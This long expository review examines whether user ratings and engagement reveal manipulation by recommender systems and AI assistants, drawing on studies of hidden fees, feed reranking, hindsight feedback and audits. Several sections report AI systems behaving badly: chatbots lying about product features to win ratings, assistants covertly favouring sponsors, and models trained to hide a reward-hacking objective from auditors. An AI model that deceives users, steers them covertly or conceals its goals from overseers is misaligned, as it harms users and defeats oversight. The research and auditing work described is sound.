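In Shi's study, 91% of participants spotted brand favouritism, whereas 14.6% of shoppers reported any bias in the concealed version of the bookshop trial. The different set-ups probably explain most of this gap. In Shi's scenario, a user asked what colour of light helps people sleep, and the manipulative reply added a list of lamps with prices. Participants could see it next to a reply without the lamps, and had just heard a question about manipulation. Someone who asks an assistant for a book expects a product recommendation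 and sees only one version of it.

Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the tactic in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%), but also that each person recognised an average of about 7.5 of 11 tactics (68%). The interviewer explained the tactic to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who recognised it only then. The lower figure is a better guide to what people notice by themselves.

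In those 310 cases, participants preferred the neutral reply 81.6% of the time. For brand favouritism, only one person in 31 still preferred the manipulative reply, which supports the assumption that people rate commercial steering lower when they notice it. But 8 of the 25 people who recognised flattery still preferred it. One person had wanted the chatbot to estimate her IQ and enjoyed getting a high number, though she did not quite believe it.

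Other participants changed their minds once they understood how the reply worked. One first found a chatbot's praise for stopping medication heart-warming, but felt deceived after comparing it with a more careful reply. A thumbs-up button would have recorded only her first reaction.

### Hidden fees at StubHub

Laboratory participants have no reason to come back, so they can't show whether manipulation drives away a company's customers. StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, ran a much larger test. In August 2015 it showed half of its American visitors the full price from the start and hid its fee of about 15% from the other half until checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the behaviour of several million users.

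Users who did not see the fee upfront were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more, according to a website about deceptive design that summarized the study by Blake and colleagues in 2023. These figures imply that the average purchase was about 6% larger. People chose better seats when every seat looked cheaper, and many did not choose again after seeing the real total.

Some users did react to the hidden fees by leaving at the checkout or going back to look at other tickets, and both were more common than when fees were shown upfront. Blake and colleagues describe a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues in which more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema chain saw a surcharge for 3D films either upfront or only at the end. Hiding the surcharge led more people to start buying a ticket but also more to give up, so sales stayed the same. Customers therefore sometimes undo a manipulation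 when they discover it in time, but the buyer of a secretly sponsored book isn't told about the sponsorship before paying.

It is harder to tell whether StubHub's customers later held the fees against it. Blake and colleagues reported in the 2018 version of their paper that the effects lasted beyond the first purchase and reached even experienced users, though on a smaller scale. Repeat customers had presumably seen the fee before, so knowing about it reduced the effect without removing it. But these results exclude anyone who left the site in disgust, and the effect on the spending of those who stayed doesn't show how many customers returned.

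Even a real loss of customers might not have changed StubHub's decision. Suppose, hypothetically, that a typical user visits five times a year with upfront fees, and that hidden fees make a purchase 14% more likely on every visit. Purchases per user would fall below the old level only if the four return visits dropped by more than about 15%, to below 3.4. With millions of users, StubHub could easily have detected a 1% decline in return visits, but it would still have sold more tickets by hiding the fees. If hidden fees had a smaller effect on experienced users, a smaller decline would cancel the gain, but a company could still see the damage and judge it worth the money.

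StubHub moved its whole site to hidden fees after an experiment that lasted less than two weeks. That was long enough to measure sales, but many people buy tickets only a few times a year, so it was too short to learn much about how often they come back.

A company can also manipulate retention. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription by deception and had deliberately made cancelling difficult. University of Chicago Computer Science reports that the case ended in a $2.5 billion settlement, including $1.5 billion for refunds. A customer who could not find the cancel button looks the same in the renewal figures as one who was happy to stay. For a paid AI assistant, too, renewals would be weak evidence of what subscribers think unless leaving is easy.

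## Recommender system studies of ratings, engagement and influence

A recommender system predicts what each user will like and chooses films, songs or posts to match. It can distort users' ratings because people often see its prediction before they rate an item themselves. The company then uses those ratings both to check the prediction and to make the next one.

### False predictions on MovieLens

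MovieLens is a website where people rate films and get predictions of how much they would like others. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had its users re-rate films they had already rated. The second ratings matched the first about 60% of the time, according to *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a university lecture that summarises the work. They matched more often when the site displayed an accurate prediction.

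For some films, the site displayed a false prediction one point above or below the user's original rating. Users' new ratings moved towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate. But Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions.

Both results can be true of the same person. A predicted rating may sway how she rates a film she half remembers, and she may still notice after a dozen films that the predictions are poor. But the system learns from her film ratings, which the false predictions have already shifted, and not from her opinion of the predictions. To find out that she distrusts them, the site would have to ask her.

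These users also had an advantage over someone buying a book, because they had seen the films and could compare each prediction with their own opinion.

### Ratings given straight after viewing

Fading memory might explain why the MovieLens users followed the false predictions. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) argue that the effect isn't limited to faded memories. They define "preference pollution" as any influence of a displayed prediction on the rating someone gives after trying the item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes three of their laboratory experiments, in which people rated things they had just seen.

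In the first, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. Most also saw a made-up prediction of their own rating, which the researchers had set at either 4.5 or 1.5. The 29 people who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average.

| How viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after "4.5" | Average rating after "1.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
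| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The prediction shifted ratings about as much when viewers saw it after the episode, so it probably changed how they rated the episode rather than how much they enjoyed it. When the researchers described the system as an early version, the gap in ratings shrank so much that it could have been due to chance. Viewers seem to have treated the prediction as evidence and given it less weight when its source sounded unreliable.

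A second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. Viewers who saw a prediction inflated by 1.5 stars rated their show 0.40 stars above the system's true prediction, and those who saw one deflated by 1.5 stars rated it 0.12 stars below. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that were off by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. Each extra star on the prediction raised the average rating by about 0.35 stars, but the effect varied widely between people. Individual participants' correlations between the size of the alteration and the change in rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

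Predicted ratings also affect how much people will pay. In later experiments, Adomavicius and colleagues let participants name their own price for digital songs. An extra star on the prediction raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

### How the pull flatters the recommender

A simple model shows what this does to the usual measure of quality, which is how close predictions come to ratings. Let *v* be the rating someone would have given without a prediction, *p* the prediction on the screen and *r* the rating she gives. With the figure from the joke experiment,

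$$r = v + 0.35\,(p-v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p-r = 0.65\,(p-v)$$

Suppose a shop displays five stars for a book that a reader would have given three. She gives it 3.7. The prediction was wrong by 2 stars but looks wrong by only 1.3, and the system appears about a third more accurate than it is. (The two television experiments imply a weaker pull, of roughly 0.2 stars for each star, which would hide a fifth of the error.)

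The false score also affects later predictions and ratings. If the system adopts 3.7 as its prediction for the next reader with the same tastes, she will give the book about 3.2. An accidental error therefore fades after a few rounds, which fits Sami's description of such manipulation as only somewhat self-sustaining. But a shop with a paying publisher would renew the false score every time. Its records would then fill up with sincere ratings, each 0.7 stars too high, which it could cite as proof that the book deserved its place.

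### Proposed corrections

Adomavicius and colleagues tested the most obvious remedy, displaying predictions differently, but none of their seven designs removed the bias. Graphics produced less bias than numbers when people had to answer with a number, apparently because a prediction influences people more when it is in the same format as their answer.

Leaving out the predicted ratings worked better. When people saw a list of items the system had picked for them, without predicted ratings, their own later ratings showed no discernible bias. When the same kind of list included predicted ratings, the bias returned. Being told that an item was recommended was not enough to change how people rated it. This is the most encouraging result in this line of research, but hiding predicted ratings removes information that people use to choose. The researchers do not know whether a prediction can help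 someone choose without also biasing their later rating.

A shop could also try to correct for the pull. It knows which score it displayed, so it can estimate *v* as (*r* − 0.35*p*)/0.65. For the reader above, this gives the correct answer, 3. But the correction is right only on average, so it would distort the ratings of people who ignore predictions, and it depends on a coefficient that varied between experiments.

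Recommenders also affect which users rate which items, which calls for a different correction. Suppose 100 readers would give a book five stars and another 100 would give it three. An accurate recommender shows the book to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. If everyone who sees the book reads and rates it, the average is 4.6, compared with 4.0 across all 200 readers. The standard fix, inverse propensity scoring, weights each rating by the inverse of the chance that the system would collect it. Each five-star rating then counts 1.25 times and each three-star rating five times, which gives an average of 4.0.

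That method requires knowing the chances, and its results become erratic when the chances are small, because a few people then represent thousands. It also assumes every rating is accurate. If a sponsor's false score had inflated the ratings, reweighting would make the sample more representative but leave the inflation in place.

### When use and stated preferences diverge

Many platforms hardly rely on the ratings users give after consuming content. They rank posts by predicted engagement, which covers anything a user does with a post. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten such actions, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the resulting rankings matched what users said they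 wanted.

Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the algorithm's top ten tweets, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The algorithm's choices did slightly better overall (by 0.06 SD) but worse among political tweets (by 0.18 SD). The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.75 SD) and left readers angrier (0.37 SD). Across all tweets, its selection contained more hostility towards the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17 SD.

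In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, and the difference was large enough for the company to keep it. A survey averaged over all tweets would also have shown a slight preference for the algorithm. People's dislike of the political tweets it selected was visible only when the survey results were broken down by topic, and a company would have to know in advance to look at politics.

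Milli and colleagues found that readers reported more happiness from the algorithm's tweets (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, with anger rising most (0.27 SD). They had expected the tweets to increase happiness and reduce the three negative emotions, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back, which might filter out content that makes people miserable.

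Surveys have a weakness too, which is that ranking by them can make a feed more one-sided. The researchers simulated a feed that ranked about twenty tweets for each user by whether the user had said she wanted more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers felt much the same about both parties as they did after the engagement feed.

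People therefore used the survey to reject what annoyed them and keep what flattered their side, much as participants in the sycophancy experiments did. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, half of them from the engagement algorithm, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. This improvement came from the researchers' rule, not from the users' answers alone.

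Recommender systems still rely mainly on engagement, partly because it is far more plentiful than explicit feedback. Every scroll produces engagement data, while few people answer surveys or press a button to reject a recommendation. Clicks and viewing time are also easy to train on because they are tied to a particular post, whereas a return visit reflects everything the person saw. However, a click may record an impulse the user would not endorse if asked.

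### Reranking a feed without telling people how

The Twitter audit used a survey to measure how people reacted to tweets. It did not change what they saw in daily life or include a question about whether they had noticed the algorithm's influence. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed what people saw on the same platform, by then renamed X. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), details the design.

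In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it pushed polarising posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

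On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party the day after the experiment ended (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts caused them.

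Hardly anyone seems to have worked out what the extension was doing. When asked whether it had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". This result is stronger than a low detection rate in a product nobody suspects, because participants knew they were in an experiment and had installed the extension themselves.

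The table sets these results for the group that saw more polarising posts beside those of the Twitter audit.

| Measure | Twitter audit: engagement ranking against newest first | X experiment: more polarising posts against unaltered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | Longer, in Twitter's own tests | No reliable difference |
| Visits per day | Not measured | 1.53 against 1.65, not reliable |
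| Share of posts liked | Not measured | 5.46% against 4.48%, not reliable |
| Share of posts reshared | Not measured | 1.07% against 0.52%, not reliable |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 SD; −0.18 SD for political tweets | Not among the main measures |
| Anger at the time | +0.27 SD | +5.1 points out of 100 |
| Feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD | −2.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Noticing the ranking | Not measured | 74.2% noticed no effect (all groups) |

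The engagement figures are weak evidence that nothing changed. Resharing doubled in the sample, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a large relative increase. Piccardi and colleagues also told participants to use X every day and paid them $20 for finishing, so visits measure approval as poorly here as they did in the stealth chatbot trial.

Questions inside the feed were better at detecting the effect. The extension occasionally inserted a short survey that looked like a post. In those answers, anger rose by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4 in the group shown more polarising posts, and both fell in the group shown fewer. The differences in emotion were no longer reliable in the final survey, when participants looked back over the week, so a company that asked only then would have missed the temporary change in mood.

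Satisfaction with the feed was not among the experiment's main measures, and angrier users are not necessarily dissatisfied, so it is unclear whether people would have rated the polarising version lower, higher or the same. The experiment does show that people's attitudes changed without their noticing, and that engagement did not reliably reflect the change.

### Experiments that found little or no influence

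Other large experiments have found no such change. Milli and colleagues cite work by Guess and colleagues, who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between parties when they measured attitudes two weeks to three months later. Another team found the same when it reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook. Showing people more content from the other side reduced hostility in one experiment and increased it in another.

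These results do not necessarily conflict with the one from X. Switching a whole feed to newest-first changes thousands of posts, some of which may calm people while others provoke them. Piccardi's team moved one narrow kind of post down the feed, which cut people's exposure to it by about 91%. They also measured attitudes the next day, and the Facebook researchers may have looked too late to detect a similar effect.

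Users' own choices sometimes explain what looks like steering by a recommender. Research found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. If a recommender has little effect on what people believe, then it matters little that ratings don't reflect that effect.

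Researchers can measure how much recommendations influence people by randomly withholding them, but not by asking people what influenced them. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) designed such a test for MovieLens in *The Value of Recommender Systems*. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into three matched sets.

- The site never displayed films in the first set as recommendations or asked about them.
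- It asked users how much they expected to like films in the second set, without revealing its prediction.
- It asked about films in the third set and also recommended them, with the predicted rating visible.

Comparing the first two sets shows the effect of reminding someone that a film exists, and comparing the second with the third shows what the recommendation adds. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) reports that recommendations had a causal effect on users in the field experiment. A bookshop could use the same method to count how many sales its assistant causes for each publisher, even if no buyer notices the assistant's influence. The count would not show whether those buyers would have been better off with another book.

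### What changes when the system writes the explanation

A feed mostly selects content that other people wrote. In the X experiment, participants could read the hostile posts in full and judge their authors, and only the ordering was hidden. An assistant that recommends a book also writes the reasons for choosing it, the description of it and the case against the alternatives. In the bookshop trial, the persuading assistants did much of their steering through lukewarm descriptions of the other four titles, which has no equivalent in a feed.

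In the anchoring results, lists with scores changed people's later ratings, while lists without scores did not, so the distortion seems to come from the evaluation rather than the selection. Assistants evaluate things all the time. "You'll love this one" predicts the user's rating without giving a number, and many people trust assistants more than viewers trusted a recommender in its early stages. Adomavicius and colleagues list the effect of written information, such as reviews, as a subject for future research.

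Words may have a weaker effect than numbers, because numbers influenced people most when they answered on the same scale, and written praise is not on a star-rating scale. In the bookshop trial, assistants that praised the sponsored title did not receive higher satisfaction ratings than the neutral one, but the shoppers were rating the session and had not read the book. Testing the anchoring effect would require giving people the same book with different recommendations and asking them to rate it after reading it.

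Assistants are also harder to study with the methods used on feeds. Researchers could compare Twitter's ranked feed with a list of the newest tweets, which involves no judgement about what people should see. An answer to "which of these books should I read?" has no such neutral version, since any description emphasises some things and leaves out others. Outsiders can also use a browser extension to move a post down a page, but to remove the slant from a paragraph they would first have to decide which sentences were slanted.

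## Tests of later feedback, disclosure and outside audits

People usually rate an assistant before they know how its advice will turn out or why it gave that advice. A company can ask for ratings later, when users know more. It can also test the assistant's answers directly, which can reveal steering that no user has noticed.

### Ratings given after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers and compared two kinds of feedback. Llama-3.1-70B, a large Meta model, simulated the shoppers.

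1. A shopper who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. In the hindsight version, the large model simulates the outcome, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution. The ordinary version skips this step.
4. The shopper compares the experience with another one and picks the better of the two. Training then favours the kind of replies that won.

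The score for actual benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The satisfaction scale also ran from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by a weaker model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

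Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth. A chatbot that persuaded everyone to buy nothing would have scored zero, so +0.18 is a modest benefit.

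In a test with 200 people, Liang and colleagues also compared a chatbot trained on immediate feedback with one trained with hindsight. Before learning the outcome, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers found out whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

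Hindsight helps because an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by lying. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told her. How long to wait is a separate question. If each later period is worth between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub> to the user, and counts γ times as much as the one before, then after *n* periods the unseen future can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

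$$\frac{\gamma^{n}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose each week with a product is worth between 0 and 1 point and counts 10% less than the week before. After four weeks, the weeks not yet observed could still change the comparison by up to 6.6 points out of a possible 10. After a year, they could change it by up to only 0.04 points.

### What hindsight misses

That guarantee depends on the rater eventually seeing everything that matters to her. Buyers in the human study learned whether their product met the requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have met it too. Someone who paid $1,800 for a television when a $1,000 one was suitable would score only 0.56 for actual benefit, but she would learn nothing that gave her a reason to complain. Economists who study credence goods call this problem overtreatment. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they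 too would have had no reason to complain if the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

The simulation can also be wrong. The weaker simulator did nearly as well as the stronger one, which is reassuring. Liang and colleagues also point out that a chatbot gains nothing by distorting a simulation that ignores what it says, but this protects only against errors that the chatbot could cause. If the simulator and the chatbot both favour famous brands because they learned from similar text, the simulation may overstate how satisfied real buyers would be with those brands.

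Feedback based on real outcomes avoids this problem, and Kongsilp's simulated shopping runs showed that models can learn from users who have seen what they got. But such feedback won't reveal a hidden reason for choosing one of two equally good books over the other.

### Disclosure followed by a second rating

A company that knows its assistant is steering users can ask them for a rating, tell them what the assistant was doing, and then ask for a new rating. The change in ratings measures how much their approval depended on not knowing about the steering.

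The announcement may change people's answers, so the procedure needs a comparison group that hears a similar announcement about an assistant that did not steer. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop trial, subtracting the neutral chat group's fall from the 5-point fall after disclosure leaves only about 2 points attributable to the concealed persuasion. Liang's human study had a similar safeguard. Ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot hardly changed, so asking people twice can't by itself explain the large fall in ratings of the other chatbot.

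A lower second rating doesn't prove that the steering did harm, because a reader who dislikes sponsorship may turn against a book she would otherwise have loved. An unchanged rating doesn't rule out influence either, since another reader may know about the payment and not mind.

The bigger limitation of disclosure is that a developer can't disclose steering it doesn't know about, such as a slight preference for one publisher that an assistant picked up in training. The developer can still tell people how their purchases turned out, because that requires facts about the products, not about the assistant's reasons.

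### Comparing answers to matched prompts

An auditor can look for an unknown preference by sending an assistant many prompts that differ in only one respect. For example, if two books suit a request equally well, changing which publisher pays should not change the recommendation. If the assistant chose the paying publisher's book 55% of the time, the auditor would need about 780 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. This test does not depend on how satisfied the buyers were.

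Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran such a test on 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. A hidden instruction encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that bias towards one airline would not distort the result. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it was almost twice the price of the alternative. On average, they did so for 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight that the user had not asked for, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time.

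Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on 12 models and confirmed the main findings, but also showed how easily an audit can go wrong. At first, their AI judge used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdicts, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected from the original results. Even after they fixed such faults, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between. An audit that compares model versions therefore has to use the same judge and code for each.

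Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence that works even if the user suspects nothing. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. But the sponsored flights were much more expensive, which a table makes obvious, and a table would not help much with a choice between two equally good books at the same price.

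### Political audits and personal accounts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the same idea to politics, with 1,350 pairs of requests that approach a topic from opposing sides. A model loses marks if, for example, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and its grades matched GPT-5's 92% of the time on a sample. The test covers single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses more realistic prompts, but it excludes behaviour tied to web search, where the choice of sources could introduce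 bias.

Tests like these can miss steering that depends on who is asking. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who used their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterm elections. Each asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions showed how much the answers varied by chance. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being told which were personalised.

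With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. It hardly ever told people how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. An audit from a fresh account would miss the slant because ChatGPT would have no history to draw on, and averaging over all users would largely cancel it out. User ratings probably wouldn't expose it either, since people tend to like assistants that agree with them.

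Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders could catch it by watching for changes in the chatbot's answers to the same prompts. In their own trial, detection would have depended heavily on the choice of prompts, because the stealth chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. An auditor who sent it everyday questions would mostly have got unremarkable replies. Velez and colleagues knew the topic and could replay people's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to see where basic income would come up, whereas an outsider would have to guess the topic. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) describes a broader search that generates everyday conversations and looks for persuasive techniques that models use without being told to persuade.

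### Searching for an unknown objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective without knowing what it was. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and asked four teams to investigate it. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. Further training rewarded it for exploiting many of these flaws, and it also learned to conceal what it was doing.

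*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful methods were searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity, which an outside auditor would not normally be able to do.

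An audit that relies only on what the model says can fail. In the open replication, auditors could get the model to reveal its objective by having it write the user's next message or continue a text about itself. After the model was trained to hide its objective, both methods almost always failed.

*AuditBench* extends the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appear in many ordinary answers. A bias against AI regulation was harder to find because it surfaced only when someone discussed specific legislation. In one version of the model with that bias, ordinary conversation revealed it in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 15 of 16 when the investigator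 used a tool that started the model's replies in many different ways.

Another model behaved normally with most users but gave only positive feedback to those who said they worked at Anthropic, much as Williams's chatbots singled out gullible users. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this behavior. When the investigator could make the model write user messages, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the model wrote messages from made-up Anthropic employees.

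Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged across tools, it ranged from 51.3% for models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour to 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A model that learned steering from user feedback would also learn it from examples, though not necessarily with training to hide it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. An audit of a model can't find an instruction that an operator adds later, so someone also has to test the finished product.

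### The case for keeping user feedback

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives companies a reason to keep user feedback rather than let AI judges decide which answers are better, even if audits can find what users miss. The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert four kinds of error, producing 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. Two models of different sizes then revised the answers with and without a simulated user's complaint. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints.

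An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions and could declare a tie. The last column covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
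| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could correct by itself, but 72.2% of the time for errors it needed feedback to correct. A judge may therefore miss the same problems as the model it is judging, which could include a preference for the same brands.

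The figures for real complaints are less certain, because human annotators and the automated check agreed only modestly on whether a problem had been fixed (κ = 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much better on inserted errors (κ = 0.81). The simulated complaints also included an explanation of how to fix the error. Without that explanation, the gain fell to 3.4 points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller one.

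All of this feedback concerned errors that someone had pointed out, so the study does not show that users can detect hidden steering. It does show that AI judges are a poor substitute for users on problems that users notice. An audit might find that an assistant favours one publisher, but the company would still need feedback from readers to learn that they found a recommended book dull.

### When the user's values have changed

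Later feedback and disclosure give people more facts, but they don't restore the standards people had before the assistant influenced them. The theory behind *RLHS* takes the user's preferences as given. That assumption fails in Carroll's example of Bob, who comes to approve of his own conversion to conspiracy theories.

Suppose an assistant spends a year steering a reader towards books by one political movement, until she shares its outlook. The company then tells her about the hidden instruction, the payments and the books she never saw. She says she is glad it happened. Her approval is sincere and well informed, but it is also a product of the steering.

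A randomised control group could show that her views had moved. Velez and colleagues used one to measure changes in opinion about basic income, without relying on anyone to notice the persuasion. But the comparison can't show whether the change was for the worse, because the steered readers would judge the change by their new values and the control group would judge it by the old ones, which aren't necessarily a better guide.
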